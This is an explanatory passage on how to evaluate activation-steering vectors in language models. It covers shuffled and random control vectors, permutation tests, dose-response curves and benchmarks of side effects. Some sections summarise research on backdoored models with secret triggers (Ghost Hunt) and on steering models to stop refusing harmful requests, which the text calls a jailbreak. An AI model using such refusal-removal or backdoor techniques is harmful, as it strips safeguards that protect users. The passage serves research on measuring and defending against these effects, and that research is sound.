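Shuffling the labels gives a control vector made by the same procedure as the steering vector, which a random vector is not. The engineer can keep the original pairs of prompts, flip a coin for each pair to decide which prompt counts as the concise one, and compute the difference of means as before. Because the labels no longer indicate which prompt is concise, this control tests whether any vector extracted from those prompts would have worked.

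Shuffled vectors can still resemble the real one, a problem that *SteerCheck* calls alignment leakage. If 50 pairs all had the same activation difference and the coin reversed 22 of them, the shuffled average would be (28 − 22)/50 = 0.12 times the real vector, and rescaling it to full length would give the real vector itself. In practice the differences vary, which reduces the overlap. But even if each one differs from the average by three times the average's length, in its own direction, a shuffled vector still typically has a cosine of about 0.3 with the real one, compared with 0.016 for a random vector. Adding more pairs does not reduce this overlap, because the shared part and the variation shrink at the same rate.

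*SteerCheck* notes that this overlap does not by itself invalidate a test against shuffled vectors, but it does make a real effect harder to distinguish. The overlap does not show up in the controls' average effect, because a shuffled vector is as likely to point against the real one as along it. The engineer should therefore check the spread of the controls' effects as well as their average.

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compared difference-of-means vectors with three kinds of control at 109 combinations of settings. On new prompts, the real vectors had an average gain of 0.124 in the intended direction (95% confidence interval 0.105 to 0.144), while all three kinds of control averaged close to zero. The first two kinds were random vectors of equal size and label-shuffled vectors. For the third, the experimenters adjusted the control vector's strength until it disturbed the model's output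 on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did. They measured this disturbance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two sets of next-word probabilities, and matched it for 94.7% of the controls they attempted.

Matching the control vector to the steering vector by disturbance answers the objection that the steering vector works only because it disrupts the model more, which matching by length cannot do. But this control only tests efficacy. Both vectors cause the same amount of collateral change by design, so if the steering vector outperforms the control, it achieves more for a given amount of disturbance, though that disturbance could still be large.

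### Vectors for other concepts

The engineer can also use a separate set of prompts to build a vector for an unrelated concept, such as weddings. Unlike a shuffled vector, this vector points toward a concept the model represents. If it reduces hedging as much as the conciseness vector does, the loss of hedging is probably a common effect of steering this model toward any concept.

A vector for a closely related concept is a more demanding control than a random vector. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) builds two vectors from instructions that differ only in the ethical framework they name. It measures how much more each vector raises the score for its own framework than the rival vector does. The vectors turned out to be interchangeable. A random control could not have revealed this, because both vectors could easily outperform it and still be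 interchangeable.

Geometry explains part of the result. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of c, their average specificity is about √((1 − c)/2) of what a push of the same size along the axis separating them would achieve. For c = 0.9, that is 22%. The study also includes a check that doesn't need a judge. If both vectors make the model write the same reply to a prompt, no scoring method can separate the vectors on that prompt. So if 80% of the replies are identical, the average difference in score cannot exceed 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

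### The reversed vector and other layers

Subtracting the steering vector changes the activations by the same amount as adding it, but in the opposite direction. General disruption should change a behavior in the same way under either sign, whereas a directional effect should reverse. Half the difference between the two effects estimates the directional part, and half their sum estimates the part that does not depend on the sign. For the second-highest strength in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, measured against no steering, these estimates are about 21 points and −4 points, so most of the effect was directional.

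A failure to reverse is harder to interpret. When Pres and colleagues subtracted a hallucination vector, false statements became clearly less probable, but adding it did not consistently make them more probable. Some behaviors may be able to shift further in one direction than the other. The result for their myopia vector is more worrying, because it made the myopic continuations less probable as well as the farsighted ones.

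Applying the same vector at another layer tests whether its effect depends on where it enters the model. If the effect is the same at every layer, including the last few, the vector may only be making certain words more likely, without changing the computation that leads up to them. A neighboring layer is a poor negative control, though, because the vector may well work there too. Activations differ in length from layer to layer, so the engineer should set the vector's strength relative to the typical activation length at each layer.

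Experimenters usually choose a layer because steering works there. Ong and colleagues, for example, chose from the layers of Gemma-3-4B at which a judge model could recognize the steered behavior more often than chance. If an experimenter tries 20 layers and five strengths for the real vector but only one combination for each control, the real vector may do better simply because it had 100 tries instead of one. To avoid this, the experimenter can give every control the same search, or choose the settings on one set of prompts and compare the vectors on another.

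Keeping the original settings for the controls also has a drawback, because a result at one strength may not hold at another. Hewitt's optimized vector, for example, steered toward a different task at each of four strengths. If a control has no effect at half the steering strength, that is little evidence about its effect at full strength.

### How many control vectors are enough

Suppose the engineer scores the conciseness vector and 99 control vectors on the same prompts. If the conciseness vector were no different in kind from the controls, each of the 100 vectors would be equally likely to come first. The chance that it beats all 99 controls would be 1 in 100, so p = 0.01. If three controls do at least as well, p = 4/100 = 0.04. In general,

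p = (1 + k)/(B + 1)

where B is the number of control vectors and k is the number whose effect is at least as large as the steering vector's. When the controls come from shuffled labels, this is a permutation test. The same calculation works for random vectors, but the claim it tests is weaker, since p = 0.01 against equal-size random vectors shows only that the steering vector is unusual among directions that barely touch anything.

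With B control vectors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), which is 0.5 for one vector, 0.17 for five and 0.048 for 20. *How Far Can You Steer?* used 20 per comparison, so it reports how often the real vector exceeded nearly all of them and does not call this a significance test. Testing 67 behaviors while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, divided equally among them, requires p-values below 0.00075 and therefore at least 1,339 control vectors.

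Testing on more prompts does not make up for using too few random vectors as controls. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* reports p < 0.001 for the difference between its steering vector and its random direction, using 100 matched pairs of outputs. The difference between those two vectors is therefore very unlikely to be an accident of sampling. But the test does not show how often another random direction would have done as well as the steering vector, and the paper calls its single random direction a limited control.

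For side effects, the engineer hopes for a high p-value, which would mean only that the steering vector reduces hedging or refusal no more than the controls do. If both the vector and the controls weaken refusal, the steered model is still less safe than the unsteered one.

### A direction that did no better than chance

*Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, November 2026) used random directions to test a plausible safety measure. A backdoored model behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, then does something its creator trained it to do. The researchers were concerned about the more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, that are labeled in their names as having had their tendency to refuse removed. Most come from individuals, and all have weights that differ from the original model's, so a user can't easily tell whether the uploader also added a backdoor.

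The team tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Because a user would not know the trigger, the team first built a steering direction without it, using a probe based on six questions from an earlier Anthropic post, which had reported that simple probes can detect backdoored models. Steering along this direction worked no better than steering along random directions. No single steering intervention switched off the backdoor across a family of models without breaking the model.

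If the team had tested only the probe direction, they might have credited that direction whenever it happened to suppress a backdoor. Random directions worked just as well, so the disturbance from steering would explain such a success better than anything specific to the probe direction. The result also shows that a direction can help identify backdoored models without giving any control over what they do.

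A direction built from the trigger itself worked better than the probe direction. It is of little use to someone who doesn't know the trigger, but it serves as a positive control. It shows that steering can affect these backdoors and that the test can detect the effect, so an insensitive experiment is unlikely to explain the probe direction's failure.

Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss damage to a model's written answers. This is probably because a multiple-choice question needs only one letter, whereas steering acts on every word of a long answer and errors can build up.

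The intended behavior can also depend on the format of the question. Pres and colleagues steered a model to be more corrigible, meaning willing to let people change it. The model agreed to authorize a change to its tone when it had two options to choose from, but without the options it replied that it could not change without proper authorization.

*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested difference-of-means vectors on multiple-choice questions, subtracted the effect of five equal-size random vectors and standardized the result. The average effect was 4.94 with the original answer letters and zero when the experimenters swapped the letters. The results hardly depended on which of the five random vectors they subtracted. A vector built from multiple-choice examples can therefore encode which letter was correct as well as what the answer meant. Experimenters can detect this by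 repeating the same questions with the letters swapped, but not by comparing the vector with random ones.

### Adding and removing a direction

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to produce a behavior, while removing it by projection tests whether it is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. If a model had two separate signals for danger, either of which could trigger a refusal, adding one would produce refusals, but removing it might change little because the other could still trigger them.

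*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) applies both tests to refusal in two small models. One direction was enough both to produce and to suppress the refusals that come from safety training. Several different directions gave similar control, so it would be misleading to call any one of them *the* refusal direction. Even five directions did not reliably control refusal in other situations, such as when an instruction tells the model to decline everything. In one model, adding directions brought little further benefit after the third, and removing them did not stop the refusals. In the other, removing them did affect refusal but also made the text incoherent, so the effect could not be considered selective.

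Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, found truth directions that were easy to read with a probe but that the models' answers mostly didn't depend on. When models from four families took on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500, they called 41 to 89% of that period's false beliefs true, compared with 3 to 6% without the persona, and the truth probe's readings shifted to match. But removing the truth directions weakened the persona's effect by only 0 to 13%.

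Neither test settles how the model normally works. Adding a direction can put the model in an unnatural state, and a direction whose removal changes behavior may play only a permissive role, like Nif's in the finches' song. The two tests are still informative together, including about side effects. If adding the conciseness direction reduces hedging but removing it does not change hedging, the model probably does not normally rely on that direction to control hedging, and the side effect is probably an artifact of adding it.

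A random direction is an even weaker control for removing a direction than for adding one. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically accounts for only about 1.6% of an activation's length, so projecting it out changes almost nothing. A fairer control removes a direction along which real activations are about as large as they are along the tested direction.

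## Dose-response curves: how effects change with steering strength

The effects of steering can depend on its strength as much as the effects of electrically stimulating visual area MT depend on the current. In MT, the directional bias seen at 10 µA usually shrank or vanished at 80 µA. A dose-response curve for a steering vector has to cover untargeted behaviors as well as the intended one.

### Why one strength is not enough

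Pharmacologists distinguish a drug's potency (how little of it is needed to produce an effect) from its efficacy (how large the effect can get). A common measure of potency is the half-maximal dose, which produces half of the drug's largest possible effect. A test at one dose cannot separate potency from efficacy. If a drug does little at 5 mg, a larger dose might do much more, or 5 mg might already produce the full effect.

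Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, found the same ambiguity in steering. Engineers usually choose a steering strength in ordinary chat, then use it in agents, which call tools and work over several turns. One way to check whether the vector still works is to divide its effect in the agent by its effect in chat. Pinto measured full dose-response curves in both settings and calculated this ratio for five combinations of model and steering goal. In all five, steering appeared stronger in the agent than in chat at some strengths and weaker at others. For one combination, the ratio ranged from 0.84 to 10.

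The ratio can also hide opposite changes in potency. Llama-3.1-8B needed a higher steering strength as an agent than in chat to reach half of the maximum effect (5.9 vs. 4.8), while Qwen2.5-7B needed a lower one (20.6 vs. 33.0). Yet at one tested strength for each model, the ratios were nearly equal (1.00 and 1.04). The fitted curves leveled off at nearly the same height in both settings, so comparing effects near the top shows little difference even when potency has shifted a lot.

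### Building a curve

The first step is to put the strengths on a common scale, because a raw coefficient means little outside its own model. The strongest doses in Pinto's tests, for example, ranged from 13 in one model to 4,096 in another. Ong and colleagues express strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at the steered layer. *Genesis Steering* (2026) makes a similar correction when it moves a vector from layer 13 to layer 16. It multiplies the strength by the ratio of the typical activation lengths at the two layers, which is 1.36 in one model and 1.14 in another.

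This correction equalizes the relative size of the push across models, but not its effect. Even on Ong and colleagues' scale, Qwen2.5-7B tolerates much larger strengths than the Gemma models do. Ratios of strengths within each model are safer for comparing models. In Pinto's tests, switching from chat to agent use lowered the half-maximal strength by 886 units in Gemma-3-12B and by only 12 in Qwen2.5-7B, but in both models the agent value was about 62% of the chat value.

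Next, the experimenter finds the usable range by raising the strength until the text starts to degrade. Ong and colleagues use the widest range in which every sampled reply passes two checks. Its perplexity under the unsteered model must be no more than 20% above normal, and it must not be too repetitive. Skipping this step can distort the results. The team originally steered three behaviors in Gemma-3-4B at 0.02, but the limit for them in a later sweep was 0.008, so the side effects recorded for those behaviors may be inflated.

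These checks have to use written replies, because the damage may not show up on multiple-choice tests. Perplexity is also a flawed way to limit steering strength, because a model successfully steered to talk like a pirate will score badly even when its replies make sense. *Genesis Steering* uses a judge model instead, and reports the share of broken and off-topic replies beside the success rate at every strength.

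Ong and colleagues test five evenly spaced strengths within the usable range and sample four replies per prompt at each strength. Pinto requires at least five strengths, with the highest at least four times the lowest and the strength that produces half the maximum effect between them. Only one of 25 pairs of curves from earlier work on agents met this standard. Pinto also ran at least five random vectors of matching length for each curve, which shows how the effect of steering in an arbitrary direction grows with strength.

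The experimenter scores the intended and untargeted behaviors on the same replies and plots both against steering strength. The plot should also show how many replies can't be scored. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) steered simulated survey respondents toward gratitude or a feeling of lacking control. The intended measure kept moving as the strength rose, but at the highest strength only 72% of the gratitude answers and 77% of the lack-of-control answers were still readable. The average at that strength covers only the readable answers, which may not be representative.

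### What the shapes suggest

The simplest dose-response curve is a straight line, where each equal increase in strength produces the same change. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward five areas of moral concern and found that a straight line explained at least 90% of the variation in each curve (R² ≥ 0.90). It therefore reports one slope per curve. If the untargeted behaviors also follow straight lines, the trade-off between them and the intended behavior is the same at every strength. But a high R² is only weak evidence that a curve is straight. If an effect grows with the square of the strength, it starts out almost flat, yet a straight line fitted to it at five evenly spaced strengths from zero still has an R² of about 0.92.

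A plateau in the targeted behavior can mean that the vector's effect has reached its maximum, or only that the metric has reached its highest possible value. For example, a refusal rate cannot exceed 100%, even if more steering would make the refusals firmer. In either case, raising the strength further produces no measurable gain in the targeted behavior but may keep changing untargeted ones.

Some behaviors hardly change until the strength crosses a threshold. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) marks three points on such curves: the flip point where behavior changes, a sweet spot, and the collapse point where the text breaks down. Side effects can have thresholds too. At strengths of 0.03 and above, steering Qwen2.5 models toward an emotion made them produce Chinese words related to that emotion. A test at 0.02 would not have shown this effect,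 and a safety filter that covers only the language of the prompt might miss these words.

An average curve can also hide thresholds. Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, notes that the same vector can work on one sample and fail on another. If ten prompts each flip abruptly, the first at a strength of 1, the second at 2, and so on up to 10, the average rises in a straight line even though no prompt responds gradually. *Genesis Steering* avoids this problem by recording the lowest strength that flips each prompt without breaking the reply.

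When a behavior's score rises with steering strength and then collapses, the fall usually reflects broken text rather than a reversal of the behavior. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, writing styles and impressions of public figures. They added difference-of-means vectors at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies from 0 to 100. For most behaviors, the intended trait grew stronger at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined. Coherence and relevance fell as the coefficient increased and approached zero at large values.

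Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance was 44.0 under steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages apparently include very strong steering, so they overstate how much steering lowers quality at a well-chosen strength. A coefficient of 20 adds twenty times the average difference between activations with and without the trait, far more than most engineers would use. The decline in quality as strength increases is better evidence, because quality was already falling while the trait was still growing stronger.

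Bas and Novak also found that the collapse came at higher steering strengths when they built the vector from more examples, so two vectors for the same behavior can have different usable ranges. The separation between a vector's positive and negative examples did not predict how well it steered (r = −0.045 across the 50 behaviors).

Fitting a standard S-shaped curve can produce meaningless results when the data include a collapse in the effect at high strengths. In one of Pinto's tests on OLMo-2-7B, the effect in the agent setting rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to −0.005 at 43, where the text was incoherent. The fitted curve sloped downward and put the half-maximal strength at 37, so the agent seemed to need 20 units more than chat. The strength at which the data first crossed the halfway mark suggested that the agent needed about 4 units less. Pinto excluded the case, which would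 otherwise have been the largest increase among the models with similar dose scales.

### A model of steering strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derive several of these shapes from a simplified language model. It turns each context directly into an activation and reads the next-word probabilities off that activation with one linear layer. They assume that it has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. Steering with a difference of means then changes the probability of a word z to

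p_α(z) ∝ p(z) · e^(α·M(z))

where p(z) is the unsteered probability, α is the strength, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. M(z) is the average log-probability of the word after contexts that express the concept, minus its average after contexts that do not.

In an invented example of steering toward joy, "ecstatic" starts with a probability of 1% and M = 2, "pleasant" with 9% and M = 1, and all other words together with 90% and M = 0. At α = 2, "ecstatic" rises to 26% and "pleasant" to 32%. At α = 4, "ecstatic" reaches 84%, but "pleasant" drops back to 14%. A word gains probability only while its M exceeds the average M of all words, weighted by their probability, and that average climbs as the strength increases. Most words therefore rise and then fall, and words unrelated to the concept peak earlier than words that belong to it.

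As steering strength increases, the total probability of the concept's words follows an S-shaped curve. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested this on eleven language models, using a judge model to measure how often the steered replies expressed the concept. The curves were mostly S-shaped, with exceptions where punctuation marks became the most likely tokens and the replies degenerated. They note that the probability of the concept's words can rise before those words appear in sampled replies, so an apparent threshold may come from how the experimenter measures the behavior.

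The theory also predicts how much steering harms general performance, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure by the increase in cross-entropy, the logarithm of perplexity. At low strengths, the increase grows with the square of the strength, so halving the strength cuts it to a quarter. This is because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest cross-entropy it can reach on its training data, and a tiny push away from a minimum raises it very little. At very high strengths, the increase levels off because normalization in the later layers makes the output depend only on the steering vector, not the prompt. Measurements on a million tokens of web text matched both predictions.

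However, an individual behavior need not be at a minimum at zero strength. Ong and colleagues found that untargeted behaviors mostly change in proportion to strength, so halving the strength only halves those side effects. At low strengths, hedging or refusal may therefore shift noticeably while the perplexity of ordinary text hardly changes.

### The margin between intended and unintended effects

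In a hypothetical example, an engineer steers a model toward conciseness and counts how many replies are concise, how many hedge when the evidence is uncertain, and how many are broken.

| Steering strength | Concise replies | Hedged replies | Broken replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 24% | 79% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 78% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 70% | 75% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 82% | 69% | 0% |
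| 0.06 | 89% | 54% | 0% |
| 0.08 | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.12 | 55% | 31% | 35% |

An engineer who tested only a steering strength of 0.02 would report a large gain in conciseness and almost no side effect. At 0.08, the same vector halves hedging. Going from 0.04 to 0.08 adds only 8 points of conciseness and reduces hedging by 29 points. No reply is broken at either strength, so a coherence check would give no reason to stop at 0.04.

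At a steering strength of 0.02, conciseness is halfway between its starting value and its maximum, and at 0.08, hedging has fallen by half, so the ratio of the two strengths is 0.08/0.02 = 4. Pharmacologists use a similar ratio for drugs, the therapeutic index, which is the dose that harms half of those who take it divided by the dose that works for half of them. A larger ratio means a wider margin for error. The ratio has no units, so it is the same whether the engineer measures strength in raw coefficients or as a fraction of the activation length.

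A ratio of 4 compares only the midpoints of the curves. Since harming half of all patients is rarely acceptable, a stricter test compares the dose at which harm begins with the dose that works for nearly everyone. Suppose the engineer wants 90% of the possible gain in conciseness and will accept a loss of 5 points in hedging. The gain requires a strength of 0.04, but the loss reaches its limit at 0.03. The stricter ratio is therefore 0.03/0.04, or 0.75, and because it is below 1, no strength satisfies both conditions. The midpoint ratio doesn't show this because hedging starts to decline at low strengths and then falls slowly.

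Every untargeted behavior has its own ratio, and the smallest one sets the limit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest first finding the highest strength before the text degenerates, then choosing a strength below it that expresses the concept most strongly while keeping the loss of quality, measured by cross-entropy, within a fixed limit. Adding a limit for each untargeted behavior would let the same procedure control side effects. In the example, it would select a strength of 0.03, where 70% of replies are concise.

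A strength chosen in one setting may not suit another. When Pinto steered Qwen2.5-7B to stop refusing, the half-maximal strength was 17.0 in chat and 6.2 in an agent. A strength chosen in chat could therefore be far too high for the agent. The margin may also change, because the curves for untargeted behaviors may not shift by the same factor.

### One vector, four tasks

Changing the steering strength can change which behavior a vector produces as well as how much of it, as happened with Hewitt's four-task vector. Hewitt trained the vector with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much, and one of the four tasks was to write replies that a judge model would rate as negative in sentiment. The change in behavior contradicts a claim in a 2024 update by Chris Olah of Anthropic that the length of a vector represents the intensity of a concept. If it did, a larger coefficient would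 have produced more of the same behavior.

The other claim is that adding vectors combines their concepts. Hewitt's pair of vectors contradicts this, since their sum steered toward a task unrelated to either. Measuring the side effects of two vectors separately therefore cannot guarantee what their side effects will be together, so an engineer who wants a model that is both more concise and more truthful has to test the combination.

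The nonlinear parts of a network make such results possible. Let x be the distance of an activation along some direction, and suppose three neurons output x − 1, x − 2 and x − 3, or zero whenever the result would be negative. If a later layer adds the first output, subtracts twice the second and adds the third, it gets 1 at x = 2 and 0 whenever x is at most 1 or at least 3, so it responds only to a middle range of strengths. A real model has many thousands of neurons with different thresholds, and gradient descent can search for a direction that activates different neurons at different distances.

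A direction therefore need not have a single meaning. A label such as "the truthfulness direction" is justified only at the strengths tested, and only when nothing else is steering the model. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* reached a similar conclusion with a different test. Shukla took vectors for 950 concepts from four steering methods and broke them down into the features of a sparse autoencoder. A vector's concept appeared among its top 20 features at most 0.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. The feature labels may partly explain this, but the result gives no support for inferring a vector's meaning from the behavior it produces.

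Hewitt's results seem to conflict with the nearly straight curves that Ong and colleagues found. Ong's team tested its significant effects for curvature, prompt by prompt, and rejected a straight line in 12% of cases for Gemma-3-4B, 20% for Gemma-3-12B and 23% for Qwen2.5-7B. Chance would produce about 5%. Fitting a curve instead of a line typically explained only another 6 to 8% of the variation, so the curvature was real but small.

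The two findings are compatible. Hewitt trained vectors specifically to behave differently at different strengths, which proves that such vectors exist but not that they are common. Ong and colleagues used ordinary difference-of-means vectors and tested only strengths that left the text intact. The ranges for Gemma-3-4B were short, and almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough range. Short ranges cannot be the whole explanation, though, because the ranges for Qwen2.5-7B were much wider and most of its curves were nearly straight too. Ordinary vectors probably behave more simply than Hewitt's.

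But Ong and colleagues' method is also biased toward finding straight lines, because they checked for curvature only in effects that already had a significant slope, over ranges that extended equally far in the positive and negative directions. If steering either way along a direction weakens refusal by the same amount, the slope is zero, so they would not have checked the effect for curvature. An engineer can catch such effects by plotting the scores at each strength before fitting a line.

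## Measuring changes across many untargeted behaviors

Before plotting dose-response curves for untargeted behaviors, an engineer has to decide which behaviors to measure. Engineers usually check that the steered model still writes fluently and does well on a knowledge test such as MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Two research groups have measured far more behaviors, and both found many side effects that the usual checks would miss.

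### What fluency and knowledge tests miss

Steering could make a model far more sycophantic, meaning quicker to agree with whatever the user believes, without changing its MMLU score. This is because the model answers each MMLU question by picking one of four options, so it cannot flatter the user, add a caveat or ask what the user meant.

A fluency check covers written answers but can miss a shift from candor to flattery, because "What a brilliant plan!" and "This plan will probably lose money" are equally fluent replies to someone about to quit a job.

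A stricter check compares the steered and unsteered models' word probabilities on ordinary requests. Before measuring any side effects, *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) discarded every steering setting that changed the probabilities for the first word of the reply to harmless instructions by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of more than 0.1. Among the settings that passed, steering models to stop refusing still typically moved scores for social behaviors such as sycophancy by about 13 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for reasoning.

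### The entanglement score

Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. Two of these remove a direction. DIM projects out a difference of means at every layer, while ACE works at one layer and sets the activation's component along the direction to a typical value instead of zero. The other three add a vector. CAA uses a difference of means computed from multiple-choice questions, and PCA and LAT use the direction along which contrasting activations, or the differences between them, vary most. For each method, the team tried different layers, and different strengths if the method had a strength setting, then kept the configuration that worked best on the intended behavior.

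Each method had five goals: to stop the model refusing, to reduce two kinds of hallucination and to reduce two kinds of bias. The team then tested the steered models on 18 datasets (17 in the 2025 version of the benchmark), which fall into seven groups. Siu and colleagues call side effects "entanglement" and measure them as

E = √[(1/n) · Σ (steered score − unsteered score)²]

where the sum runs over the n datasets outside the group that the steering was meant to change. This is the root mean square of the changes. Suppose steering moves a reasoning score from 80% to 79%, a sycophancy score from 70% to 58% and a morality score from 75% to 79%, with higher scores being better. The changes are −1, −12 and +4 points, and their squares are 1, 144 and 16. The average of the squares is 53.7, so E is about 7.3 points.

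Squaring gives large changes most of the weight. In this example, the change in sycophancy accounts for 144/161, or 89%, of the total. Squaring also removes the signs, so the improvement in morality raises the score just as a decline would. Siu and colleagues therefore also add up the squares of the harmful changes alone, which here make up 145/161, or 90%, of the total.

The score also depends on which datasets the benchmark includes. Adding seven datasets on which nothing changed would lower E in the example from 7.3 to 4.0, although the model would be as sycophantic as before. An entanglement score is therefore useful for comparing methods on the same benchmark, but an engineer still has to look at the individual changes.

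### Which groups moved

The table gives the entanglement in percentage points, combined across the five methods and three models. It leaves out political views, for which no direction of change counts as harmful.

| Group | What the tests cover | Steering to remove refusal | Steering to reduce hallucination | Steering to reduce bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declining harmful requests | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
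| Hallucination | Inventing facts, contradicting a supplied text | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | Stereotyping, agreeing with toxic statements | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Social behaviors | Sycophancy, brand bias, posing as human, feigning friendship | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | Science questions from school to expert level | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Epistemic integrity | Common misconceptions, changing a text's meaning when rephrasing it | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
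| Normative judgment | Short moral dilemmas | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Reasoning moved by less than 2 points in every case, while social behaviors and normative judgment usually moved most. The worst individual drops were much larger than these averages, reaching 76% for a social behavior and 26% for commonsense morality. Of 990 individual changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, so they made up 84% of the total squared change.

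The test format may partly explain the small effect on reasoning, since the reasoning questions are multiple-choice and the social behaviors require written replies. But it can't explain the whole gap, because scores on the moral dilemmas, which are also multiple-choice, moved by up to 9.7 points.

Some of the smaller figures may be mostly noise. Each social behavior has only about 110 test prompts. If steering flipped one answer in ten, with each flip equally likely to help or harm, the score would still typically move by about 3 points. That is close to the 3.7 and 4.2 points for social behaviors under bias and hallucination steering. The harmful shares in those two cases, 67% and 62%, were also fairly close to the 50% expected from random flips. Under refusal steering the harmful share was 99%, so the 12.9-point change reflects a real decline.

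However, steering a model to stop refusing is a jailbreak, not an attempt to make it safer. Siu and colleagues did not test steering toward more refusal, because earlier work had found that this makes models refuse everything. The largest numbers in the table are therefore a poor guide to what happens when an engineer steers a model toward honesty or caution.

Averaging over methods hides how much the effective ones changed untargeted behaviors. On the validation prompts, DIM and ACE got the models to answer 54 to 80% of harmful requests, while the other three methods never exceeded 7%. A method that barely changes the behavior it targets will usually have few side effects, so an entanglement score is hard to interpret without a measure of efficacy.

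### Opposite shifts in different models

*SteeringSafety*, by Siu and colleagues, measures political views by having the model choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement. Steering models to contradict the supplied text less often, which reduces one kind of hallucination, moved Gemma-2-2B to the left and Llama-3.1-8B to the right. Across all hallucination steering, the paper reports shifts ranging from 25% right to 28% left. The abstract on the conference's website gives a narrower range, from 21% right to 19% left. In both versions, the direction depends on the model, so an engineer cannot learn it by testing a different model.

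The evidence that the models' political views changed is less clear. In the standard runs, about two thirds of the steered Llama's answers and a third of Gemma's were not one of the permitted choices. The team therefore scored this test by which of the two letters the model assigned a higher probability. That makes the results comparable, but it records a preference between two options when the model would often have chosen neither in its own written answer. Qwen-2.5-7B gave almost no invalid answers, so its results do not have this problem.

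Behaviors that sound related did not reliably change in the same direction. Steering Llama-3.1-8B to judge moral dilemmas better raised its accuracy by up to 21 points, but two of the most effective methods also made it more biased. Of two methods for reducing invented facts in the same model, PCA also reduced contradictions of the supplied text, while CAA increased them. Each kind of hallucination or bias therefore needs its own test.

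### A matrix of 67 behaviors

Ong and colleagues listed 67 behaviors from seven kinds of use, covering ordinary habits of writing and helping as well as safety. The behaviors included asking clarifying questions, using analogies, making the smallest possible change to code and refusing borderline requests. The researchers then steered each behavior and scored all the others to produce a cross-effect matrix, with one row per steered behavior and one column per measured behavior.

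The researchers used 96 prompts, 16 from each of six sets: ambiguous requests, coding problems, questions about a supplied document, messages from upset customers, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. They designed the prompts so that each behavior could appear without being requested. Each prompt got 20 replies across the range of steering strengths, so steering one behavior took 1,920 replies, and steering all 67 took about 128,000 per model. A judge model scored every reply on all 67 behaviors, producing more than 8 million scores per model.

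For each prompt, the team fitted a straight line to the scores at different strengths. Suppose a prompt's average hedging scores are 3.2, 3.1, 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8 at strengths of −0.02, −0.01, 0, 0.01 and 0.02. The slope is −10 points per unit of strength, which is a change of −0.4 points over the full range of 0.04. Each entry in the matrix is the average slope across prompts.

The change of −0.4 is the difference between steering most strongly against the intended behavior and steering most strongly toward it. Compared with the unsteered model, hedging falls by only 0.2. The study's main figures are also differences between these two extremes, so steering in only one direction should produce roughly half the reported change.

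Ong and colleagues kept a row only if steering changed the intended behavior, which left 52 rows for each of the two Gemma-3 models and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then tested whether each average slope differed from zero, using a correction meant to keep false positives to about 5% of flagged effects.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs tested | 3,432 | 3,432 | 3,102 |
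| Significant side effects | 1,124 (33%) | 1,676 (49%) | 1,562 (50%) |
| Average number per steered behavior | 22 | 32 | 33 |
| Median size, on a four-point scale | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share larger than half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

Side effects were therefore common, though most were small, and their number depended on which behavior was steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward initiative (volunteering suggestions that the user did not ask for) changed 36 other behaviors, while steering toward detecting harmful intent changed only 9. The largest side effect in that model came from steering it to explain its policies more clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

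The remaining half to two thirds of pairs may still have side effects. The study could typically detect only changes of about 0.10 points or more, and showing that a change is negligible takes a different kind of test. The significant results were fairly consistent, however. When the team rebuilt each matrix separately from each half of the prompts, the two rankings of effects had correlations of 0.73 to 0.86. At least 99% of the 100 largest effects in each half had the same sign in the other.

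Side effects between behaviors are not symmetric. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The behaviors with the most side effects also differed between models, so a list compiled for one model is of limited use for another.

### One pattern behind many side effects

Each model shows more than a thousand significant effects, but these may not all be separate changes. One way to check is to assign one number to each steered behavior and one to each measured behavior, chosen so that the product of each pair is as close as possible to that pair's entry in the matrix. If the products fit the matrix well, many of the side effects are versions of the same change.

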